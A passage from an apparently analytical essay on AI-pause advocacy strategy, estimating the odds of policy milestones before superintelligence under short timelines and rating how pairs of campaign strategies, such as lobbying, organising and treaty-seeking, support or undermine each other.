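| PauseAI's target for reaching critical mass | 2 to 3 years | About 36% | About 88% |
| A treaty that takes as long as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 years | 13% | 77% |
| A stigma that takes as long as the one on smoking | 50 years | Under 0.1% | 8% |

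The two years for the SAFE AI Act include six months to pass it and 18 months before most of its measures start. Its emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, and may be the most valuable part of the bill for anyone who shares Christiano's view.

Trying to change social norms slowly makes sense only to someone who expects superintelligence to take decades, and relying on one political party makes sense only if there is time for at least one more presidential election. Christiano's rate implies about a 42% chance of reaching January 2029 without superintelligence, so a campaigner who accepts that rate should put most of her effort into emergency powers, state laws and agreements between current governments.

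Some people in the industry have given up on laws and treaties altogether. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks they underestimate how quickly Congress can act, and that relying on companies to slow themselves down would be "a terrible plan". Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act only seven weeks after the draft it came from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing it. The forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI failure in banking or aviation would quickly change what politicians were willing to consider.

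Quick measures can also make slow ones possible. Suppose superintelligence had a one in three chance of arriving each year, and a state law cut that to one in six after the first year. The chance of having five years to negotiate a treaty would rise from 13% to 32%. This is the best argument for partial laws if timelines are short, but it applies only to laws that slow AI down. A law that required companies to publish their safety plans might do a lot of good without giving diplomats more time.

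PauseAI's organising doesn't fit neatly into either group, because building a mass movement may take years but volunteers trained this winter can visit their representatives in the spring. The timetable matters more for its choice of projects. Sending organisers to start new chapters makes sense if there are several years left, while a campaign with one year might do better to focus its existing members on a few lawmakers who could change the outcome of a vote.

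### How the strategies combine

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far. Several could change depending on the details of a law or how a particular group behaves.

| Pair of strategies | Effect on each other | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing lawmakers and organising voters | Supporting | Lawmakers who understand the danger can expect thanks for acting on it |
| Briefing lawmakers and condemning AI companies | Undermining | Groups that fear losing relationships or funding stay silent |
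| Condemning AI company staff and recruiting them | Undermining | People seldom help a campaign that wants to shame them |
| Marching for a pause and marching against present harms | Neutral | A joint march is larger, but no more people on it want a pause |
| Seeking a ban and winning over environmental groups | Supporting | Their members add weight to the same demand |
| Seeking a ban and passing laws with real powers | Supporting | A pause would need the regulator's staff and authority |
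| Seeking a ban and passing a weak law that overrides the states | Undermining | It removes stronger laws and makes the problem look solved |
| Backing a party champion and organising voters | Supporting | Voters can see which candidates to reward |
| Backing a party champion and seeking a treaty | Undermining | A treaty needs senators from both parties |
| Lawful marches and civil disobedience | Neutral | Studies of radical flanks found small effects in both directions |
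| Drafting laws and preparing for warning shots | Supporting | Politicians can act before public attention fades |
| Passing state laws and seeking a treaty | Supporting | Laws that slow AI leave more time to negotiate |
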